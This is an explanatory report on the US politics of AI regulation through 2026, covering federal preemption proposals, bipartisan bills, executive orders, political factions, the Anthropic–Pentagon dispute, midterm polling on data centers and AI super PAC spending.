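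The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would leave state child safety laws alone. This answered one of Blackburn's main objections but did not settle the wider disagreement among Republicans, which became visible when the White House published its framework for federal legislation in March 2026.

Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* contrasts two Republicans' reactions to a Los Angeles jury verdict that found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Representative Kat Cammack of Florida played down the verdict's importance for AI legislation. Hawley called it hugely significant and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Republicans also disagreed about copyright, which the White House preferred to leave to the courts, and about how to respond to local opposition to data centers.

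Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Senator Mark Warner called the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez plan to halt data center construction "idiocy". A Democrat could want to regulate AI companies and still oppose stopping their growth.

### A bipartisan draft with opponents in both parties

On June 4, 2026, three House Republicans and three House Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the compromise would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models but still let states regulate how people and businesses use the models. Colorado's new rules on AI decisions would probably have survived, since they apply to use.

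In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

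AI safety groups objected to the loss of state power. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the draft turned the minimum protection set by states into a maximum. States could not respond to new dangers for three years, a long time in AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national law should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaced.

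On this view, preemption trades state laws for federal rules, and its value depends on how strong those rules are. The dispute is therefore different from one over states' rights. Someone who believes states should govern themselves would reject even a strict federal law that overrode them, while someone who mainly wants safer AI might accept it.

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft on the day of its release, though Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's leaders, said it did not speak for the party's leadership. Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said a successful bill needed support from more members and organizations. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed preempting state laws, so Trahan had broken with important groups in the Democratic coalition.

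Republican leaders did not back the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but planned to look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. He did not say which state laws a bill should block, or for how long. The draft had supporters in both parties, but neither party had adopted it.

President Trump sometimes complicated the party division too. In June, he said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving the public a stake in them, days after Sanders had proposed that the government take a half stake in the largest ones. Public ownership of companies is not a traditional Republican policy, though Trump and Sanders might have wanted very different versions of it.

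### Many bipartisan bills, few votes

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors and would impose stricter requirements on larger developers. The bill also kept the idea of uniform national standards.

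It joined several other proposals, many of which had sponsors from both parties:

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Independent audits and reports of serious incidents |
| Federal testing program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests of advanced models |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A way to shut down powerful models, and federal power to order it |
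| Ratepayer Protection Act | Husted (R) | Limits on charging households for data centers' grid upgrades |
| Data center moratorium | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Halt to construction |

A bill with one sponsor from each party is weak evidence that the other 533 members of Congress agree. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), none of the safety bills seemed close to having enough support in September. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but doubted it would advance soon. Cantwell opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak, which left room for a deal.

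Republican leaders had little reason to push for new AI rules. Trump rejected them, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could regulate themselves. Tillis disagreed with Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax", but he wanted industry to take the lead. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress might at most pass a weak measure on electricity costs before the midterm elections. Newsweek later reported that the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to limit those costs, had failed.

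### What will the new Democratic majorities do?

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans bills to shield consumers from the cost of powering data centers, require independent tests of advanced models, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named energy costs as a priority. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio wants to combine proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy into one bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

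Trahan is already planning a more ambitious FRONTIER Act. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says the first version reflected what seemed possible under Republican control. The update would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, make companies report near misses, and let the government pause dangerous models. These changes may satisfy some Democratic critics, but they could drive away the Republicans who supported the original.

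Democrats will need some Republican votes to pass a law that Trump opposes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year. Republicans had considered the same tactic for preemption in 2025. Mills also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

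The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two coalitions that could supply the missing votes. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would restrict data centers and the power of AI companies. In the other, more business-friendly members of both parties would combine safeguards with support for research and faster AI adoption. The think tank prefers the second coalition and may overstate how separate the two are, since protection from higher electricity bills, for example, could appeal to both.

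Preemption may be harder for Democrats now that they can write the federal standard themselves. Illinois already requires annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, so a national law with weaker audits would repeat the problem Carson saw in the June draft. A stronger law might persuade some Democrats to override the states, but it would appeal less to the Republicans who wanted preemption to reduce regulation. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect state laws to keep differing, though they think a federal standard is possible.

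Even without new laws, Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI acted in unintended ways. As committee chairs, Democrats will be able to compel testimony. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath.

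Votes on AI may also become more partisan in 2027 partly because of who sets the agenda, even if no one changes their mind. Under Republican control, leaders could keep bills to restrict AI off the floor, which spared their members from choosing between Trump and worried voters. Democratic leaders can schedule those votes and have an incentive to pick proposals that unite Democrats and embarrass Republicans.

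## How has AI safety moved between and within the parties?

AI safety had support in both parties before it had many organized opponents in either. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI head Sam Altman suggested at a Senate subcommittee hearing that the government license the most powerful models. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, agreed. In September they published an outline for a law that would have set up an independent licensing body and let people sue AI companies for harm.

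That month Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also began a series of nine closed forums on AI, which he organized with one other Democrat and two Republicans. The guests at the first forum included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and union leaders. Schumer said they all raised their hands when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. Hawley stayed away and complained that senators were taking private advice from monopolists.

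Raising a hand did not commit anyone to a particular rule. The Center for AI Policy's *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* conceded that none of the bipartisan bills then before Congress seemed close to passing.

### One order, and a promise to repeal it

President Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order in October 2023. It used a 1950 defense law to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. The order also covered discrimination in housing and the courts, workers' rights, privacy and visas for AI experts. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

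President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI combined AI safety with subjects on which the parties had long disagreed. Congress had not voted on the order, so no Republican had a record of supporting it. In December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to stop the use of AI for censorship. The Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to cancel it, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

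The same month, Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz objected to Biden's policies on taxes and cryptocurrency as well as AI. After winning, Trump chose another technology investor, David Sacks, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

The policy analyst Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, explains why these donors gained so much influence. Unlike religious conservatives, the tech right brings few voters, and most of those live in California, which Republicans won't win anyway. But its money gave it a large say over policies that few voters cared about, and the party lost little by conceding them. This fits the theory of Bawn and colleagues that organized groups have the most freedom on issues that voters aren't following. It also implies that the tech right should lose influence as AI becomes more salient.

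Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

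The institute's work changed less than its name. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI still had voluntary agreements to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, a process that began under Biden. In December 2026, Trahan called the main federal testing office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that still left out the word "safety".

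### What do people hear in the word "safety"?

Many conservatives associated "safety" with the "trust and safety" departments that remove posts from social media, which they accused of suppressing their views. In February 2024, Google's image generator drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi uniforms, apparently because the company had trained it to avoid showing only white people. Google apologized, but the episode gave critics a memorable example of a company putting its politics into a model. Vance brought up similar images in Paris. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "ideological neutrality".

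Vance also warned that safety rules requested by a large, established company may benefit the company more than the public. Such rules can burden smaller competitors more heavily. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Some people on the left share Vance's suspicion. Gallagher (2026), in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, warns Democrats against letting companies fund safety initiatives while trying to shape regulation in their own favor.

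The record only partly supports this theory. Altman asked for licenses in 2023, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed or criticized the stricter SB 1047, which some small technology companies supported. Legislators can also exempt small developers, as Obernolte and Trahan did in their draft.

People who hear "safety" as a promise of public protection may still expect different things. Gage notes that the word can refer to human extinction, bias and discrimination, or children's use of chatbots, depending on who is listening. A candidate who promises "safe AI" could therefore please both a researcher who wants to pause AI development and a parent who only wants age limits. Pollsters who ask about "AI safety" without defining it may find agreement that would disappear if they described a bill.

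### Why did Trump restore some oversight?

In 2026, AI models became much better at finding weaknesses in software. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that White House officials drafted a new order in response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Some officials had compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for new medicines.

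Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony after Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks objected. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something only "doomers" wanted (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a similar order on June 2. The main change was that the government would get early access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90.

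| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold |
| What companies must do | Report training and safety test results | Nothing, but they may offer early access |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, harm to workers | Cyberattacks |
| License needed for release | No | No, and the order does not authorize one |

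The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives the details of Trump's order, still criticizes the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints".

Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* called the order a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. The administration now accepted in principle that the government should examine some models before release, but companies could still refuse. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

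Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite worry, arguing that officials could use open-ended orders to gain control over AI, including its content. This was the suspicion that safety leads to speech control, now directed at a Republican order. The administration still finalized the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

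### Six factions

By then, the two party labels no longer described the debate well. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) presents it as a contest among many voices and ideologies. Gage's guide for the Higher Ground Institute sorts the participants into six factions. The institute is itself a political actor, and its sister organization, Higher Ground Labs, invests in technology for Democratic campaigns. The guide describes the AI populists as part of the progressive movement and uses some of their language about oligarchy and corruption, but Gage warns against giving them too much credit for their election record.

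The tech right believes AI will bring abundance, from cures for diseases to much faster economic growth. Its members think delay would hurt people who need these benefits and would help China, so they want a single permissive federal law.

The AI safety faction believes advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so binding rules have to come first. *A guide to the AI tribes* (Justen) traces the faction's growth to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, initially doubted that AI safety deserved its money but later became a major supporter. Members still disagree about whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

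The AI ethics faction wants to address harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced models. Ethics researchers objected that the call focused on speculative dangers at the expense of present ones, according to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas.

AI populists are mainly concerned with who has power. Gage says they think most people are open to AI but don't want a few billionaires to control it. They treat job losses, surveillance and deepfakes as real problems and as ways to organize people around larger demands. Some want to stop data center construction, while others would rather tax AI use, through a "token tax", to get companies to negotiate.

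MAGA populists want to protect families, workers and local communities from the technology industry. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* connects their views to Christian social thought and to the factory closures that followed globalization. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, warns that AI could help wealthy companies impose "technofeudalism".

Pragmatists work more on the text of bills than on campaigns. They argue that a limited rule protects more people than a strong one that can't pass. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, which paired limits on state laws with new federal duties, is an example of this approach, though its sponsors might not call themselves pragmatists.

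Most politicians don't belong firmly to any of these groups. The American Conservative puts the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a middle camp that favors business and growth but has no strong convictions about AI. The factions compete to persuade these politicians, so a faction's importance depends on more than its size.

| Policy | Who tends to agree | Where agreement ends |
|---|---|---|
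| Independent audits of AI | AI safety, AI ethics | Whether to look mainly for catastrophic risks or discrimination |
| Keeping state AI laws | AI safety, AI populists, MAGA populists | Whether to give them up for strong federal rules |
| Limits on data centers | AI populists, MAGA populists | Construction unions want the jobs |
| Protecting children from chatbots | MAGA populists, some AI safety groups | Civil liberties groups reject age checks |
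| Limits on surveillance | Progressives, libertarian Republicans | How far to regulate companies as well as government |
| One national standard | Tech right, some pragmatists | How strict the standard should be |

Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes the agreement on audits, comparing them to existing checks in accounting and aviation. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes the common ground on surveillance, where Casar hopes to work with libertarians to stop data brokers from selling Americans' personal information.

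The alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws ranged from Sanders to Bannon, but it may be unable to write a bill of its own. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that most of its members, including unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. These allies helped safety advocates block federal preemption, but they also made a deal with the tech right harder to reach.

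### Republicans against their own White House

Hawley has supported AI rules since before Trump's second term, and The American Conservative says opposition to AI has become increasingly central to his political brand. The skeptics also include more conventional Republicans, such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. DeSantis has proposed an AI bill of rights for citizens.

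Several Republican principles conflict when applied to AI. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* lists small government, distrust of technology companies, American jobs and supremacy over rivals. A ban on chatbots for minors, for example, conflicts with small government, while a hands-off policy conflicts with distrust of technology companies. Even the tech right is divided on China. Sacks and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while many conservatives who are otherwise friendly to AI oppose it.

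Some critics blamed Trump's advisers, which let them oppose his policy without opposing him. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump's adviser David Sacks represented an industry whose interests conflicted with those of Trump's base. The conservative group Humans First organized protests against data centers while professing loyalty to Trump. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that grew in opposition to President Obama. But people familiar with the administration told Axios that the group had no influence there, and some conservatives accused it of being a front for the left.

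Republicans also found it hard to change course while in power. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that turning against AI would break the alliance between the tech right and the MAGA movement. It would also mean criticizing the government's own record. This may explain why the June order was voluntary and limited to security, which let the administration respond to a danger without giving up its opposition to regulation.

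Sacks had already left his post as White House AI adviser when he objected to the May draft. The American Conservative reports that optimists and skeptics are both trying to win Trump over, and that the optimists are still in control. Trump's views may be flexible, but he has said publicly that data centers produced "LIQUID GOLD" and that Democrats must not be allowed to make the country lose AI to China.

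### Democrats without a common position

Leicht argued in *Three Fault Lines* that the left had not yet faced a question about AI's direction that it couldn't answer. Data centers have since become such a question. In 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centers, the first statewide moratorium. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive Democrat who had wanted a three-year pause, began touring the state to press Hochul to sign a stronger law. Meanwhile, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, courted companies that build data centers, according to Patheos' *AI as Political Issue*.

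Democrats cannot settle their position on AI by following labor unions, because the unions want different things. Gage reports that construction unions want to build data centers, while two unions representing teachers and professors help fund a group that campaigns against candidates supported by the AI industry. Actors and writers are in a separate dispute over consent and payment when companies train AI on their work.

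Democrats also disagree about whether attacking technology companies wins votes. In "Smart Republicans Are Terrified", Winsor (2026) quotes Democratic strategists who say the backlash suits the party perfectly, but finds its leaders reluctant to lead it. Progressives cited in Common Dreams' "F*ck the Consultants" (2026) think candidates fear attack ads paid for by AI companies.

Dave Vorland, a former Biden official, advises caution for another reason in a report for the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group with ties to the technology industry. Saunders summarizes the report in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. In a November 2025 poll, seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2. People may dislike the industry as a political idea but like the companies whose products they use. Most of the chatbot companies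 were not among the seven, so the result is a poor guide to how voters would react to criticism of AI developers.

Pressure on Democrats grew as the midterms approached. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had threatened to organize opposition to candidates who did not commit to safety rules. By the end of the month, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described the party as testing anxiety about AI as a theme for the next presidential race.

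### Can a company acquire a party label?

Anthropic has come closer than any other large AI developer to being identified with a party. In October 2025, Sacks accused it of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would help its business. Early in 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any such restrictions. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, calling it a "radical left, woke company", and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

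Courts have ruled differently under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

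Anthropic had tried to avoid a partisan image by appointing a former official from Trump's first administration to its board and giving money to Public First Action, an advocacy group led by one former Democratic and one former Republican member of Congress. But a company doesn't fully control its political image, because a president can give it a label it doesn't want.

The label is more likely to last if the public and Republican officials accept it. In a Harris poll published about three months after the break with the Pentagon, Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic almost equally, so Trump's words had not yet produced a large party gap. Republican officials didn't all follow him. Senator Thom Tillis criticized the Pentagon for conducting the dispute in public, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, condemned the designation.

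Democrats have not embraced Anthropic. Many AI populists distrust all the large developers, and Gage says that even safety advocates are divided between those who call Anthropic a hypocrite and those who see it as their best hope. The government also needed to know what Anthropic's models could do, and one of those models partly prompted the June order on early access. So far, few people outside the White House have repeated its description of Anthropic as a company of the left.

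### Does AI safety need both parties or one?

Safety advocates disagree about whether to keep the issue bipartisan. Public First Action supports candidates in both parties because its leaders believe that both have to treat the issue as their own. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and a rule with supporters in both parties is more likely to survive a change of government. Groups such as Tomorrow Together, which Gage counts among the AI populists, would rather make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies. A party that expects to gain votes from an issue has a reason to put time and political capital into it, and neither party had that incentive to pass the bipartisan bills of 2023.

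A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose advocates look ten years ahead, a period of five Congresses. A bipartisan law has a probability q of passing in each Congress, and once passed it remains in force. The expected number of Congresses with the law in force is:

**Σ [1 − (1 − q)ᵗ], for t = 1 to 5**

Now suppose a law backed by only one party passes whenever that party controls the government, and the other party repeals it after taking control. If the first party is in control for two of the five Congresses, the law is in force for two, and the bipartisan strategy does better if q is above about 17 percent. If the first party is in control for only one, q has to be above only about 7 percent.

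But the other party may fail to repeal the law. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes on final passage, and it survived when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2017. If one party passed an AI law in the second Congress and it lasted, it would be in force for four of the five Congresses, and q would have to be about 49 percent for the bipartisan strategy to do as well. The case for bipartisanship is therefore much stronger for executive orders, which a new president can cancel in a day, than for laws.

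The calculation also assumes that adopting one strategy leaves the other party's views unchanged. Many advocates fear that a Democratic champion would turn Republicans against AI safety, as Al Gore may have done with climate change. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), a LessWrong post by garrison, disputes that this happens with popular issues. It argues that Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular, and that conservatives praised Sanders for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras even while saying they disliked him.

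These examples show that partisan criticism can work, but garrison chose them to make a point, so they aren't evidence of how often it fails. Research on party cues suggests that whether such criticism works depends on how firm people's opinions already are. Republican voters did not simply follow Trump on preemption, which is encouraging for advocates who want a partisan champion. But their views on a technical matter, such as when an auditor may examine an unreleased model, are probably much easier to change.

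The two camps differ less over whom to fund. The same post recommends supporting right-wing groups that worry about AI, because Trump may remain president for two more years and his supporters can reach him more easily than Democrats can. Trahan, whose first bill had a Republican partner, now faces a similar choice in Congress. Letting the government pause dangerous models would give Democrats a clearer position to campaign on but would also bring back something close to the licensing power that Hawley supported in 2023 and that Trump left out of his order.

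## Did the 2026 midterms make AI a party issue?

In the 2026 midterm campaign, many Democrats ran against data centers, and Republicans struggled to respond. Yet most Republican voters didn't want a data center nearby either. The dispute was mainly about power bills, water and land, and it divided politicians much more than voters.

| Oppose a data center in their own community | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
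|---|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts survey, August | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| CBS exit polls, November | 87% | 78% | 62% |

In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Newsweek. The party gap was 24 points in the August survey (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026) and 25 points in the November exit poll (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). The last months of the campaign therefore don't seem to have widened the gap, although the August survey covered all adults and the exit poll covered only voters.

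By the formula, party explains about 8 percent of the variation in the exit poll answers. In Congress, it may explain about 41 percent of the variation in Newsweek's data center scores.

### Why did politicians divide more than voters?

Part of the contrast comes from what the polls and scores measure. Lundry reports that in a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers across the country, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Members of Congress mostly take positions on the national build-out. A Republican voter can therefore agree with the party's leaders that America should build data centers and still oppose one nearby.

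President Trump also made it harder for Republicans to follow their voters. In August he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". A Republican candidate who attacked data centers risked contradicting him, while Democrats could add them to their existing argument about high prices and favors for the rich. In Ohio's Senate race, for example, Democrat Sherrod Brown accused Republican Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers.

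Data centers also fall under energy and environmental policy, which the parties had fought over for decades. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned environmental harm and 15 percent mentioned quality of life, including noise. In a national survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for harms from AI. It is therefore hard to tell what someone thinks about AI models from their opposition to a data center.

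Some Republicans changed their position on data centers before the election. A memo from the party's Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck, and Husted sponsored the failed legislation to limit their effect on household bills. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, cites a Democratic adviser who noticed that Governors Greg Abbott, a Texas Republican, and Josh Shapiro, a Pennsylvania Democrat, became more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. If more Republicans become skeptical, data centers could stop dividing politicians by party.

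### Forty of 41 local votes

Voters in dozens of towns and counties also decided directly on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

Lundry, who built an online tracker of these votes, found that the restrictive side won 46 of 47 measures. It took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes, but its support depended on how directly the measure dealt with data centers.

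| Type of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| General rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for a data center seeking a tax break and passed with 87 percent of the vote. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot didn't mention data centers, so that result is hard to read as a vote for them.

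Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Local measures appear on the ballot without a party label, so a Republican could vote against a data center without voting for a Democrat. But towns with strong opposition are the most likely to hold such votes, so the margins probably exaggerate opposition nationwide. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents forced a vote by collecting signatures against the rezoning of about 546 acres, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn it.

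### Was AI a major factor, or the least important one?

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concluded from results like these that the midterms had been "the data center election after all". But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the reasons for people's votes in his survey, at 1 percent.

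NBC named each issue and asked voters to rate it, and they could give the same high rating to any number of issues. The shares who called an issue crucial or major were 90 percent for government corruption, 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran, 73 percent for immigration enforcement and the 56 percent for AI and data centers. These shares add up to 382 percent, so voters rated an average of almost four of the five issues crucial or major.

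A forced-choice question makes people pick one issue from a list. If every voter cared most about prices and second most about data centers, none would pick data centers, but 100 percent might say they cared about them if asked directly. A forced-choice question can also hide a connection between issues, because a person who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may choose "cost of living".

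| Survey | Question | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rate it as a factor in your vote | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | Rate it as a factor in your vote | About 25% crucial |
| NBC, October | Name the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Name the most important issue in your vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Choose what drove your vote | 1% |

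TrueDot.ai tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33 percent of everyone asked said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but both halves answered the same pollster at the same time, so the 24-point difference is good evidence that wording matters.

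None of these questions shows how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned data centers. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but many would have anyway. Most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican.

An issue can still decide a close race even if few people put it first. Brown beat Husted by about 5 points, so a switch by 2.5 percent of voters would account for the whole margin. Even Cygnal's 1 percent could have changed a margin by 2 points if all of those people had switched. It seems unlikely that they all did, because people who care most about an issue often already support the party that agrees with them.

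Campaign evidence is mixed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters in a poll for the environmental group Climate Power. This might be the start of issue ownership, but Climate Power had a reason to publicize such a result, and an advantage measured during a landslide may not last.

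Dave Vorland, the former Biden official, found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to exploit. Democrats in harder races may also have been more willing to try the message, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of whether it worked.

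### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal candidates by November 6, according to Gage. Of that, groups aligned with the industry's push for light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million. The figures come from a tracker that collects reports to the Federal Election Commission (Transformer, *About This Tracker*).

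| Network | Main funders | Choice of candidates | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Supported both parties, mostly in safe seats | Lost its competitive Senate and House bets |
| Public First | Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and its researchers | Supported both parties | Democrats won, most Republicans lost |
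| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Opposed candidates, nearly all Republicans | Every target lost |

People from Anthropic helped fund the largest group that wanted stronger rules, so it would be misleading to describe this as the AI industry against its critics. Anthropic also gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. That condition may have had a limited effect, because a grant for other work can free a group's remaining funds for elections. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to one of Public First's super PACs in a single reporting period.

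Other totals for AI money are higher because they count different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a second tracker that put spending at $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) found that AI companies and wealthy individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits, including money those groups had not yet spent. Cryptocurrency groups account for $170.5 million of a widely reported $250 million figure, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

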